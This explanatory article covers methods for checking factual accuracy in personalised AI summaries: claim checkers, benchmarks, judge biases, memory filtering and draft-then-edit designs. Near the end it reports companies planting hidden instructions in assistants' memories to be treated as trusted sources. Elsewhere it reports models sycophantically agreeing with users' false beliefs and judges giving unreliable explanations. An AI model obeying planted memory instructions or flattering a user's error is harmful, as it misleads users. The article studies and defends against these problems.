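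Other researchers tried entailment models, which judge whether one statement follows from another. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the poor early results to a mismatch in length, since the models had learned from pairs of sentences but researchers were giving them whole documents. SummaC splits the document into sentences, scores pairs of source and summary sentences, and combines the scores. Its balanced accuracy was 74.4% on six datasets, 5 points higher than earlier work.

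Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim scores 50%, no matter how rare unsupported claims are.

A single sentence can mix true and false statements. For example, "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool because few people used it" could report the vote correctly but give the wrong reason. FActScore, first used on biographies, splits a text into short factual statements, checks each one against reference material, and reports the share that the material supports. *FActBench* (2025) adapts this method to a user-supplied document and accepts a statement only if two different checking techniques support it.

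Results can depend on how a method splits the text and where it looks for evidence. Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries using FActScore and three similar methods. The human summaries scored higher than the models' under all four, but the top-scoring model was not the same under every method.

### How accurate current checkers are

The usual test of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which combines 11 datasets. Each item has a document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The checker can be a prompted general language model or a smaller model trained for the task. One small model, MiniCheck, matched GPT-4 after training on synthetic examples. Small models also cost less to run, which matters because a long answer requires many separate checks. Running the benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as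 little as $1 with a small model.

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose among fixed answers and give a probability for each instead of writing text. The five best systems on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026 were all decision models, with balanced accuracy between 78.5% and 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a product that combines the verdicts of three commercial models, which is a tie with the best single model given the 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the product. Scores have risen slowly, as the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B had already reached 77.6% in the *HalluGuard* (2025) comparison.

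Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five decision models and the general model GPT-6 Sol on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages. The three best had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Total cost |
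|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |

The right choice of checker depends on what happens to flagged claims. If a person reviews them, false alarms take up the reviewer's time but missed errors reach the reader, which favours GPT-6 Sol. If the software deletes them automatically, GPT-6 Sol would also remove a lot of accurate text.

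A swapped name typically leaves one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary, and such an error is especially easy to miss. On the benchmark's set of longer news summaries, one of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's system caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries when it checked each summary as a whole. The full system, which breaks claims into parts, caught 33. Most of the additional errors it caught were of a kind that user information can cause, such as reversing two sides or naming a writer whom the article never names. But it still missed 24, and it rejected more accurate claims than the single model on 10 of the 11 datasets.

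A checker's accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a test of MiniCheck on 120 RAGTruth responses, which measured the probability that the checker scores a random faithful response above a random unfaithful one (0.5 is chance). The result was 0.950 for question answering, but 0.708 and 0.723 for the other two tasks, summarising and turning data into text. None of the benchmark's datasets was designed to test claims about the reader, so a developer has to measure accuracy on those claims separately.

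### Two bodies of evidence

Since a news article rarely supports claims about its reader, and a profile is not evidence about the event, it is safer to test each claim against the two separately:

1. Split the text into claims and replace pronouns with names. Keep any attribution, because "you mentioned low attendance" is a claim about the user, whereas "attendance was low" is a claim about the pool.
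2. Mark each claim as being about the event or about the user.
3. Test every claim against the source document alone, and then against the profile alone.
4. If neither is enough, and the claim concerns how the event affects the user, test it against the two together.

Each claim then gets one of four labels. "Both" includes claims that follow only from the two together.

| What supports the claim | If it is about the event | If it is about the user |
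|---|---|---|
| Source only | Faithful | An error, unless the source is about this user, such as the minutes of a meeting they attended |
| Profile only | An error | Faithful to the profile, but possibly irrelevant |
| Both | Faithful, because the source supports it | Faithful |
| Neither | A contradiction, a fabrication or background from elsewhere | A guess or an invention |

If a product allows the output to include true background information, claims about the event that neither the source nor the profile supports also need to be checked against outside knowledge. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that judging answers strictly by a reference text produces mostly false alarms when the goal is to determine whether the answers are true.

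Suppose the Marsh Lane article, which gives repair costs as the reason for the closure, also gives 30 June as the date. The user's profile records that they have a season ticket for the pool and two children, and that they think the council is closing the pool because few people swim there. The model writes:

"The council voted 7 to 4 to close Marsh Lane pool because so few people use it. You won't be able to use your season ticket there after 30 June, and your children will have to give up their lessons at the pool."

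| Claim | About | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool. | Event | Source only | Keep |
| The council's reason was low use. | Event | Profile only | Remove |
| The user has a season ticket for the pool. | User | Profile only | Keep |
| The user can't use the ticket there after 30 June. | User | Both together | Keep |
| The user's children have lessons at the pool. | User | Neither | Remove |

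Checking against the article alone would pass only the first claim. Checking against the article and profile combined would probably pass four, including the false reason. Checking against each separately passes three and catches both errors. The second and third claims have the same label but opposite verdicts, so the checker has to identify what each claim is about.

Strictly, the profile supports only the claim that the user believes in low use, so a careful checker might label the second claim "neither". The verdict would be the same, but the "profile only" label also shows where the error probably came from.

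### Facts that models invent about users

The children's lessons are an example of over-inference, the term Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) use in *The Personalization Mirage* for claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. Their benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users. One user, for example, works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel. Twelve models received three such facts about each user and then carried out six tasks for that user.

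Claude Opus 4.7 extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the results and sorted them into four groups:

- Grounded claims restate what the user said.
- Reasonable claims go one common-sense step further.
- Stereotype claims rely on a group the user belongs to, such as a modern apartment for a software engineer.
- Fabricated claims have no basis in the three facts.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims classified as fabrications or stereotypes. It averaged 41.6% (31.1% fabrications and 10.5% stereotypes) and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Only about a quarter of claims were grounded.

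| Task | Over-inference rate |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Identify what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 27.0% |

These rates are probably much higher than a news summariser would produce, since a summary need not say anything about its reader. Some of the tasks also ask for guesses, such as what the model thinks the user's home looks like, and the user knows that the answer is speculation. An invented achievement in a letter of recommendation is more serious because the employer reading it does not know that it was invented.

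The models did much better when asked directly what they could infer from the three facts. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. This suggests that much of what the models invent is due to the demands of the writing task.

Asking a model to audit its own text is a weaker safeguard. Sun and colleagues found that self-audits helped identify a given model's worst outputs but were no use for comparing models. Qwen3-8B flagged over-inference in 13.0% of its own claims, while the judge found it in 48.7%. Kimi K2.5 flagged it in 58.2%, while the judge found it in 43.1%.

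Invented facts can also enter the profile. In a pilot with two users, GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round of conversation to 125 after the eighth. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The prompt encouraged this growth by instructing models to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them. Still, if an assistant stores its guesses, later claims that repeat them will pass a check against the profile. Claims about the user should therefore be checked against what the user said or entered.

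### True sentences that mislead

Claim checks cannot detect misleading omissions. If an editor deletes the two errors from the pool summary, every remaining statement is true, but the reader still does not learn why the council is closing the pool.

A coverage test looks for gaps like this one. Before the model writes anything, someone who has not seen any profile lists the facts in the source document that every reader must receive. For the pool article, the list might be:

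- The council decided to close the Marsh Lane pool.
- Seven councillors voted for closure and four against.
- The council gave repair costs as its reason.
- The pool closes on 30 June.

The checker then determines whether the summary states or clearly implies each fact. The edited summary fails because it contains only three of the four facts. A percentage score would be too lenient, because the missing fact can be the one that corrects a reader's mistake. The two sides of the vote count as one fact, so a summary that mentions only the four opponents gets no partial credit.

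Min and colleagues offer a way to write such lists. They studied human-written summaries to find the kinds of information that matter in each field. For news, these include the immediate impact, official statements, counter-arguments and future implications. They then used GPT-4o to generate candidate facts of each kind for every document, and a vote among three models to choose which to keep. Because these lists describe an ideal summary, a compulsory list for personalised summaries should be shorter, to leave room to adapt the selection to the reader.

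Omission is common even without user information. The six large language models in that study scored 83% to 89% for faithfulness on English documents but covered only 37% to 55% of the key facts. Many of the missing facts may have been dispensable, so these figures don't show how often the summaries misled anyone. Human annotators also agreed more about whether a summary contained a given fact than about whether a sentence was faithful. Their agreement was 0.79 for facts and 0.58 for faithfulness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

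Other benchmarks pair the two kinds of check. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes FACTS Grounding, which first checks whether a response properly addresses the request and only then whether the source document supports it. Without the first step, a model could avoid errors by writing very little.

The coverage test does not measure emphasis. A summary passes whether it gives the repair costs in its first sentence or in its last, so a person still has to judge whether the arrangement misleads.

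### Errors in human labels

Researchers judge automatic checkers by their agreement with human labels, but those labels contain errors too. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply this rule when they give a summary a single label.

Five language models marked every sentence in four collections of summaries as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). The strict rule corresponds to the lowest mark in a summary, and a general impression corresponds to the average. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the lowest mark is 0 and the average is 0.67. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest mark for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

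Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest mark more than the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' marks with a person's on 492 sentences and found error rates low enough to rule this out. They also reviewed summaries that annotators had called faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence or sentences. Across the four collections, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences they examined did contain errors. Annotators should therefore label each claim separately, especially in personalised summaries, where one wrong name may be the only error.

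Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found further problems in two older datasets. They looked at summaries for which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed but the original human label differed. Two reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from the other. But the reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, so this is weaker evidence than a blind review.

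Arguments from models can improve human labels if they present both sides. Min and colleagues showed annotators one model's argument that a sentence was faithful and another's that it was not, each with references to the source. The resulting labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% when measured against two experts' labels, compared with 80.1% for those in an earlier dataset.

### Errors in model judges

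A model judge can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to the texts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to choose the better of two summaries. In most tests, the two were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older method's, then told the judge that the labels were reversed. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases.

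Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding hardly helped. It helped to make them collect quotations for each criterion first and then score the summaries using only those notes, which changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases.

The judges' explanations were also unreliable, changing substantially with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. A persuasive explanation is therefore not evidence that the judge relied on the text. These were small models choosing between nearly equal summaries, and larger models checking single claims may be more consistent. Testers can still easily hide which output is personalised and require the judge to quote its evidence before giving a verdict.

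The choice of judge can also decide which model wins. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compares two models on 30 questions that the supplied material answered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat a Llama model by 0.10 when Haiku itself was the judge, but the difference was −0.02, too small to separate them, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but the paper attributes most of the change to Haiku's general leniency, since Sonnet found more unsupported additions in both models' answers.

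Min and colleagues also found that models' assessments of their own summaries were biased. When Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries, they dealt with this by using five models as judges and discarding each model's verdict on its own summaries.

### How many human labels a judge needs

A developer can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on a sample of claims that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that applies directly to claim checks. Let p be the share of all claims that the judge accepts, a the share of supported claims it accepts, and r the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The corrected share of supported claims is

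s = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1).

Suppose a is 0.9 and r is 0.7, close to the rates of the single decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's test. If the source and profile properly support 95% of a system's claims, the judge accepts 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 87%. If adding user information lowers the true share to 85%, the judge accepts 81%. The measured fall is therefore 6 points, while the real fall is 10. The formula recovers the true shares. For example, (0.87 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 is 0.95.

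The correction is only as precise as the estimates of a and r. If the judge has checked a very large number of claims, the variance of s is approximately

[(1 − s)² r(1 − r) / m₀ + s² a(1 − a) / m₁] / (a + r − 1)²,

where m₀ is the number of unsupported claims in the human-labelled sample and m₁ is the number of supported ones.

In an example from Lee and colleagues with these values of a and r, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example accepts 30% of answers, which makes the corrected score exactly zero, and intervals near zero are unusually short because the method cuts off negative values. By the same formula, if 90% of a system's claims are supported, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 440 randomly chosen claims.

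Even that sample gives only a rough estimate of how many errors the judge misses. Only about 44 of the 440 claims would be unsupported, so the estimate of r would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes roughly 320 unsupported claims, and finding that many by random sampling would require over 3,000 labels. It is more efficient to look for them among claims that several different checkers reject, and to add a random sample of accepted claims so that the estimate includes errors all the checkers miss. The developer then has to weight the two groups by how common they are.

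These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. Claims from the same summary often share a cause of error, so the sample should cover many summaries and users. Claims about the event and claims about the user need separate samples, as do texts written with and without user information, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. The developer can reuse the human labels after changing the judge or its prompt, but has to run the new judge on the same claims to get new values for a and r.

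## Choosing which user information reaches the model

Claim checks find errors after the model has written them, but a developer can prevent some errors by controlling what user information the system stores, which entries it fetches for a request, and which of those it puts in the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the memory about Councillor Hale, the model cannot copy Hale's name from it. However, a filter strict enough to keep out harmful entries tends to keep out useful ones too.

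### Why a search returns memories that do not fit

A similarity search ranks memories only relative to each other, so one always comes first, even if none is relevant. Suppose a user asks how to bake bread, and the closest memories concern a season ticket, a parking complaint and a holiday, with similarities of 0.14, 0.12 and 0.11. A system set to return three memories will return all three.

One remedy is to give the model only memories that meet a minimum similarity. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a minimum of 0.5 in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, using PersistBench, whose items are chosen because they make models fail. The minimum reduced the average rate of leakage, in which memories from one area of life affect an answer about another, from 56.2% to 24.4%. But it raised the rate at which models failed to use a helpful memory from 23.3% to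 71.3%.

One likely reason is that a memory can matter without sharing the subject of the request. A penicillin allergy is important when someone asks what to take for a sore throat, though the memory and the request share few words or ideas. Conversely, the memory that a user thinks the Marsh Lane pool is closing because few people swim there would be a top match for a request to summarise the article about the closure. A minimum similarity threshold would let that memory through, even though it is the one most likely to spoil the summary.

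### What OP-Bench measured

OP-Bench, by Hu and colleagues, is the largest test of how retrieved memories affect answers. They took long conversations between pairs of people, treated one speaker in each pair as the user, and built 1,700 test items around 20 users. Six models answered the items without memories and with four memory systems, which returned up to five entries per question. A higher score means less unwanted personalisation.

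Memories lowered the average score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system. The published averages combine the categories inconsistently. Giving the three main categories equal weight narrows the range to about 32% to 54%.

Most of the items do not test accuracy:

| What the items test | Number of items |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same personal material across related questions | 882 |
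| Personal references in answers that do not need them | 418 |
| Accepting a false account of what the user said or did earlier | 200 |
| Accepting a false statement about the world | 100 |
| Siding with the user on a question of values | 100 |

A low average therefore mainly indicates answers that are repetitive or needlessly personal. The 100 items with false statements are the most relevant to factual accuracy. In one, a user who teaches a gardening class asks whether it is proven that gardening can remove all of a city's pollution within a week. GPT-4o-mini, given memories of the class and of the user's roses, called this "such an interesting point" and praised the user's love of plants.

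| Model | No memories | Plain similarity search | Three more elaborate systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8–44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 61.6 | 55.8–62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.2 | 48.8 | 51.2–55.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.6 | 59.8 | 57.0–59.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 59.8 | 52.1–53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 56.9 | 40.8–48.4 |

Every model's score for resisting the false statement fell by at least 26 points with any memory system. Hu and colleagues conclude that more elaborate systems, which summarise the user's character or link events together, cause more over-personalisation than plain search. That is true of needless personal references, but most models resisted false statements about equally badly with both kinds of system.

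The test's scores are unsuitable as estimates of how often users encounter these problems, for two reasons. Reviewers kept an item only if they judged the answer with memories to be worse than the answer without them. The prompt also told the model to act as the user's friend and to use relevant memories to make its reply "personalized and engaging".

To look for a cause, Hu and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the six models. After adjusting for length, they found that tokens in the memories received more than twice as much attention as tokens in the user's question. This result is consistent with the finding that words in a prompt become more likely to appear in the output, but a high attention weight does not prove that a token changed the answer.

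### Filtering memories after the search

Since a search returns unsuitable memories, a developer can add a step that cleans them up. Hu and colleagues tested five methods:

- Reminder asks a model to keep only the memories that are directly useful for the question.
- Few-Shot-CoT makes the same request, but adds worked examples and has the model reason in writing first.
- Self-Critic has the model draft an answer, criticise its use of the memories and rewrite it.
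- ComoRAG condenses the memories into at most five findings.
- MARAG turns them into short notes that contain only relevant information.

GPT-4o-mini's average score improved most, from 46.3 to 66.4, when Few-Shot-CoT filtered the output of the memory system Mem0. The same method also caused the largest loss on LoCoMo, a test of recalling facts from the user's own conversations. That score fell 8.5 points when the method filtered the output of another memory system, MemOS. Mem0's LoCoMo score could not fall much, because it was only 6.1 before filtering.

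The trade-off is easier to see within one memory system. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores with MemOS:

| Method | Avoiding references in unrelated answers | Resisting false statements | Recalling the user's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 44.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 |
| Reminder | 63.7 | 62.2 | 74.2 |
| Few-Shot-CoT | 79.8 | 46.4 | 69.4 |
| Self-Critic | 46.6 | 50.6 | 84.1 |
| ComoRAG | 43.6 | 62.8 | 77.9 |
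| MARAG | 77.3 | 54.0 | 75.1 |
| No memories at all | 99.9 | 81.0 | – |

Few-Shot-CoT was the best of the five methods for unrelated questions and the worst for false statements, probably because it removes only memories unrelated to the question. It would keep a memory about gardening when given a false claim about gardening. A developer who chose a filter by its average score could therefore pick one that does little for accuracy. Reminder gave the most even improvement here but lowered recall by 3.7 points. No method brought the model close to the resistance it showed without memories.

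### Asking whether the user wants the memory used

Feng and colleagues treat the problem as working out what the user means. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with stored preferences and labels whether the model should ignore each preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. People checked the 953 pairs in the main test set.

People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though the models were prompted to judge whether the preference applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people rejected all of them in 75% of cases and the models in at most 12%. Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but four models are too few to establish a trend. Although GPT-5 did worse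 than GPT-4.1, the small Qwen model did worst on single preferences.

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, asks how a user with a given wish would have phrased the request. If q is the request, m the memories and i a possible intention, it estimates

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m).

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with intention i would write q. The second is how plausible the intention is for this user before the request arrives. Language models cannot estimate these probabilities reliably, so the method uses ranks. For each intention, the model generates the request the user would have written, then ranks the intentions by how close these requests are to the real one. It separately ranks the intentions by plausibility, and the method selects the intention with the lowest sum of ranks.

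For the user who likes music with a strong rhythm but wants audio to help with sleep, the ranks might be:

| Possible intention | Fit with the wording | Plausibility for this user | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm audio, whatever the user usually likes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Music with a strong rhythm | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Some of each | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The wording of the request favors calm audio, even though the user's tastes alone would favor rhythmic music, because someone who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have said so.

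On requests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner treated every preference correctly in 24.0% of answers, compared with 6.7% for the best simpler prompt. Feng and colleagues also report that it resolved about 80% of the bad cases collected from a large commercial assistant. But a plain prompt already treated every preference correctly in 48.2% of those cases, compared with 73.4% for RP-Reasoner.

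RPEval does not measure factual accuracy. For example, a user who asks why the pool is closing may be glad that the assistant remembers their interest in it, but the stored explanation for the closure can still be false.

### Sorting memories by domain

It takes less work to keep every memory and change only the layout of the prompt. Many assistants insert memories as one flat list. Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort them under headings such as health, finance and employment, to make it easier for the answering model to identify related memories. They tried a fixed set of eleven headings, a version that could add new headings, and a version with subheadings.

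The version that could add headings worked best. Across seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, it lowered leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points from the 56.2% measured with a flat list. It also slightly reduced failures to use helpful memories, from 23.3% to 20.7%, whereas the minimum similarity reduced usefulness. Fixed headings lowered leakage by 5.7 points and subheadings by 4.2.

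Headings hardly affected sycophancy. On items designed to provoke it, the failure rate was 96.5% with a flat list and about 95% with headings. This is probably because a belief that prompts the model to agree usually belongs to the same domain as the question, so the heading marks it as relevant. The method also works less well for memories that span several domains. The test used at most about 16 memories per question, far fewer than a long-term user would accumulate.

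### Removing clicks that do not reflect interest

News sites face a similar choice when they build a user's profile from clicks. In a study of headlines, Liu and colleagues found that one randomly chosen user left 28% of clicked articles within ten seconds. Their system, PHG-DIF, discounts such clicks. It also ignores clicks on the 0.1% of stories with the highest click-through rates, because people open those regardless of their interests. It then builds the profile from three views of the remaining history: the latest 30 clicks, clicks from the past week, and articles the user read for longer than average.

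For the social security article, where an earlier model had inserted Melania Trump's name, PHG-DIF generated "Exploring implications of Trump's proposed social security cuts". Its output for the story about Kevin Durant also contained the correct name, where the earlier model's output had Stephen Curry's. In the study with five graduate students, PHG-DIF's average rank for consistency with the article was 1.62 and GTP's was 1.68, a difference too small to separate the two with so few raters.

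The main scores are weak evidence of accuracy because they measure how closely each headline matches a reference headline that a language model wrote and people selected. On single-word overlap, PHG-DIF scored 24.33 and GTP scored 24.01. Removing the filter for popular stories lowered PHG-DIF's score only to 24.12.

PHG-DIF is also meant to personalise breaking news less than other stories. But the published formula multiplies the user vector by the estimated probability that a story is breaking news, which appears to give the vector more weight for breaking news.

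Filtering clicks gives better evidence of what a user likes, but it would not have prevented the Justin Rose headline, because a golf fan may read every Tiger Woods story to the end.

### Whether users prefer answers that use their memories

All these methods rest on the assumption that the right memories improve an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a direct test of this with 87 people, who compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the same model wrote both answers, one with nine retrieved memories and one without. The models were prompted to use memories sparingly, where relevant, or as much as possible. After quality checks, 821 judgments remained.

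| Instruction and model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparingly, all models | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant, all models | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| As much as possible, all models | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Where relevant, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Where relevant, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
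| Where relevant, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

With the ordinary instruction, participants had no clear preference overall, but their reactions differed greatly by model. They tended to like how GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 used their memories and to dislike how Gemini 3.1 Pro used them. The researchers selected the 15 of each person's 100 questions for which memories changed the answer most, so these results do not describe ordinary use. Participants' choices were also somewhat unstable. When ten of them repeated their comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

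Automatic judges chose answers with memories much more often than the participants did. In comparisons where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 as a judge chose it 67.2% of the time, and a reward model given the memories chose it 81.1%. A developer who tunes a memory filter against such a judge will probably let too many memories through.

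Preference is also a different matter from accuracy, since a user may like an answer that confirms a mistake.

Interviews help explain why people reject accurate memories. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users of AI companions about what their companions remembered. One had asked for an iced drink on a hot day, and the companion still gave its usual reminder to avoid anything cold. Another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?", because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Some complained of the opposite problem, that information they had supplied on purpose never affected later answers.

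Guo and colleagues turned these accounts into a prompt called Reconsider. Before using a memory, the model checks whether it is still valid, whether the user has permitted its use, whether it adds anything, and whether the present moment justifies it, and decides how much of it to use. The model can then ignore the memory, let it shape the answer silently, mention it, or ask the user first. Two model judges, and no users, compared 400 pairs of answers. The judges favoured Reconsider by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, though the advantage was not statistically clear for the GPT and Claude models.

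### Wrong, outdated and planted entries

Even a perfect relevance filter would let through entries that are relevant but false. The 2025 survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* distinguishes errors in retrieving memories from errors in updating them, such as wrongly changing or deleting an entry. Updating errors put false information into the store, where every later answer can draw on it.

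In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often memory systems make such errors. They simulated years of conversation for 20 invented users and recorded what a system should have stored after each session. Where they could inspect a system's stored entries, the accuracy of those entries was never above 62%. Five of the six systems missed more than half of the changes in users' circumstances. In one example, a user reported a promotion to Senior Researcher, and the system later gave her title as Lead Research Scientist.

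The simulated assistant also sometimes mentioned false details that the user never confirmed. The systems kept between 19% and 55% of these details as memories, so an assistant's mistake can become part of the user's profile. When the systems' memories were used to answer questions about the users, 15% to 30% of the answers were wrong or invented, and others were missing. MemOS did best on most measures, but several of the researchers had helped develop it.

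Other people can deliberately plant entries in an assistant's memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants remember them as trusted or preferred sources, using instructions that users would not notice. All the companies were real businesses, and some offered health or financial advice. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and how well they worked varied between assistants and over time. If one succeeds, a summary could favour the company's account of events, and the reader would have no reason to suspect it.

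Recording where each entry came from makes these problems easier to catch:

| Information kept with the entry | Problem it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| The user's original words | The system misunderstood or embellished them |
| The date, and any earlier entry it replaced | The entry is out of date |
| Whether it came from the user, a web page, the assistant or a model's guess | Someone planted it, or nobody ever said it |
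| Whether it describes the user or the outside world | The system treats the user's belief as a fact |

A planted instruction can look like a request from the user, so the record has to trace the text to its original source, not just to the user's account. One simple rule for a summariser, based on the last row, is to include entries about the reader's needs and knowledge and leave out entries that make claims about the event. The model would then receive the entry about the season ticket but not the one about the belief that attendance was low. However, the summary could no longer acknowledge the reader's belief while correcting it.

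Users can correct some errors themselves. Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's stored memories and delete any they do not recognise. Guo and colleagues' interviewees also wanted to inspect, correct and delete entries, and one wanted the companion to ask before using them. But a full list may be too long to read. In Chen and colleagues' shorter test, Mem0 stored about 800 entries per user and MemOS about 3,600. An assistant could instead show, beside each answer, the few entries it used, so that the user can check them when an error would matter.

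## Writing from the source first and adapting the text afterwards

Even after careful filtering, the model usually reads the remaining user information together with the source document. An entry about a season ticket, for example, may be accurate and relevant but still influence how the model interprets an article. A developer can prevent this by withholding user information until an earlier step has established the facts from the source.

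There are two main ways to write from the source first and adapt the text afterwards. In draft and edit, a model writes a neutral answer or summary, and a later step edits it for the user. In extract and select, a model lists the facts in the source document, and later steps choose among them, order them and put them into words for the user.

The draft-and-edit approach replaces the single distribution p(y | x, u) with two. The system samples a draft d from p(d | x), then the final text y from p(y | d, u). The draft doesn't depend on the user information u, so a user's history of Tiger Woods stories can't cause the draft to mention Woods, though it can still cause the edit to add him.

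### One article and two readers

Suppose the article about the Marsh Lane pool contains six facts, and a summariser has to summarise it for two readers. One is a swimmer with a season ticket who thinks the pool is closing because few people use it. The other is a taxpayer who follows the council's spending.

| Fact in the article | For the swimmer | For the taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool. | Required | Required |
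| It gave repair costs as its reason. | Required | Required |
| The pool closes on 30 June. | Required | Required |
| The council expects the repairs to cost £2 million. | Leave out | Include |
| Season-ticket holders can claim a refund until 31 July. | Include | Leave out |
| Councillor Hale spoke against the closure. | Leave out | Leave out |

With draft and edit, the neutral draft might be: "The council voted 7 to 4 to close Marsh Lane pool on 30 June because of repair costs, which it expects to reach £2 million." The edited versions might then be:

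- Swimmer: "Marsh Lane pool closes on 30 June, so you won't be able to use your season ticket there after that. The council voted 7 to 4 to close it because of repair costs."
- Taxpayer: "The council expects repairs to Marsh Lane pool to cost £2 million. Because of the cost, it voted 7 to 4 to close the pool on 30 June."

Both are accurate, but the swimmer doesn't learn about the refund because the draft left it out. An editor that sees only the draft could add it only by guessing. Editing can also change a fact. For example, writing "Closing the pool will save the council £2 million" would turn an expected cost into a certain saving.

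With extract and select, the model starts from the whole list of facts. Someone has already marked the required ones, as for a coverage test, without seeing either profile. The swimmer's version can now say, "Marsh Lane pool closes on 30 June, and you can claim a refund on your season ticket until 31 July. The council voted 7 to 4 to close it because of repair costs."

If no facts were required, a selector given the swimmer's belief might leave out the repair costs, and the swimmer would go on blaming low attendance. Selection alone can't add low attendance to the summary, because the list doesn't mention it, but a model given the profile again while writing could add it.

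### Pref-Aligner

GTP (General Then Personal, 2023), an early example of draft and edit, writes a news headline and then customises it using the user's click history. Its headlines ranked well for consistency, but this doesn't show that separating the two steps helped, because GTP was also built on a pretrained model. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) describes a similar design for general assistants, with a rewriter trained to adapt generic responses to the user.

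Pref-Aligner, by Okite and colleagues, needs no training. It runs the same model twice with different prompts, first as a generator and then as an aligner. The generator receives only the question. The aligner receives the question, the generator's response and the user's preferences, with an instruction to adjust the response "without re-answering the original query". If no preference is relevant, it should return the response unchanged. Okite and colleagues reason that a good draft is already close to the personalised answer, so a small edit should be more reliable than writing an answer that has to be correct and personalised at once.

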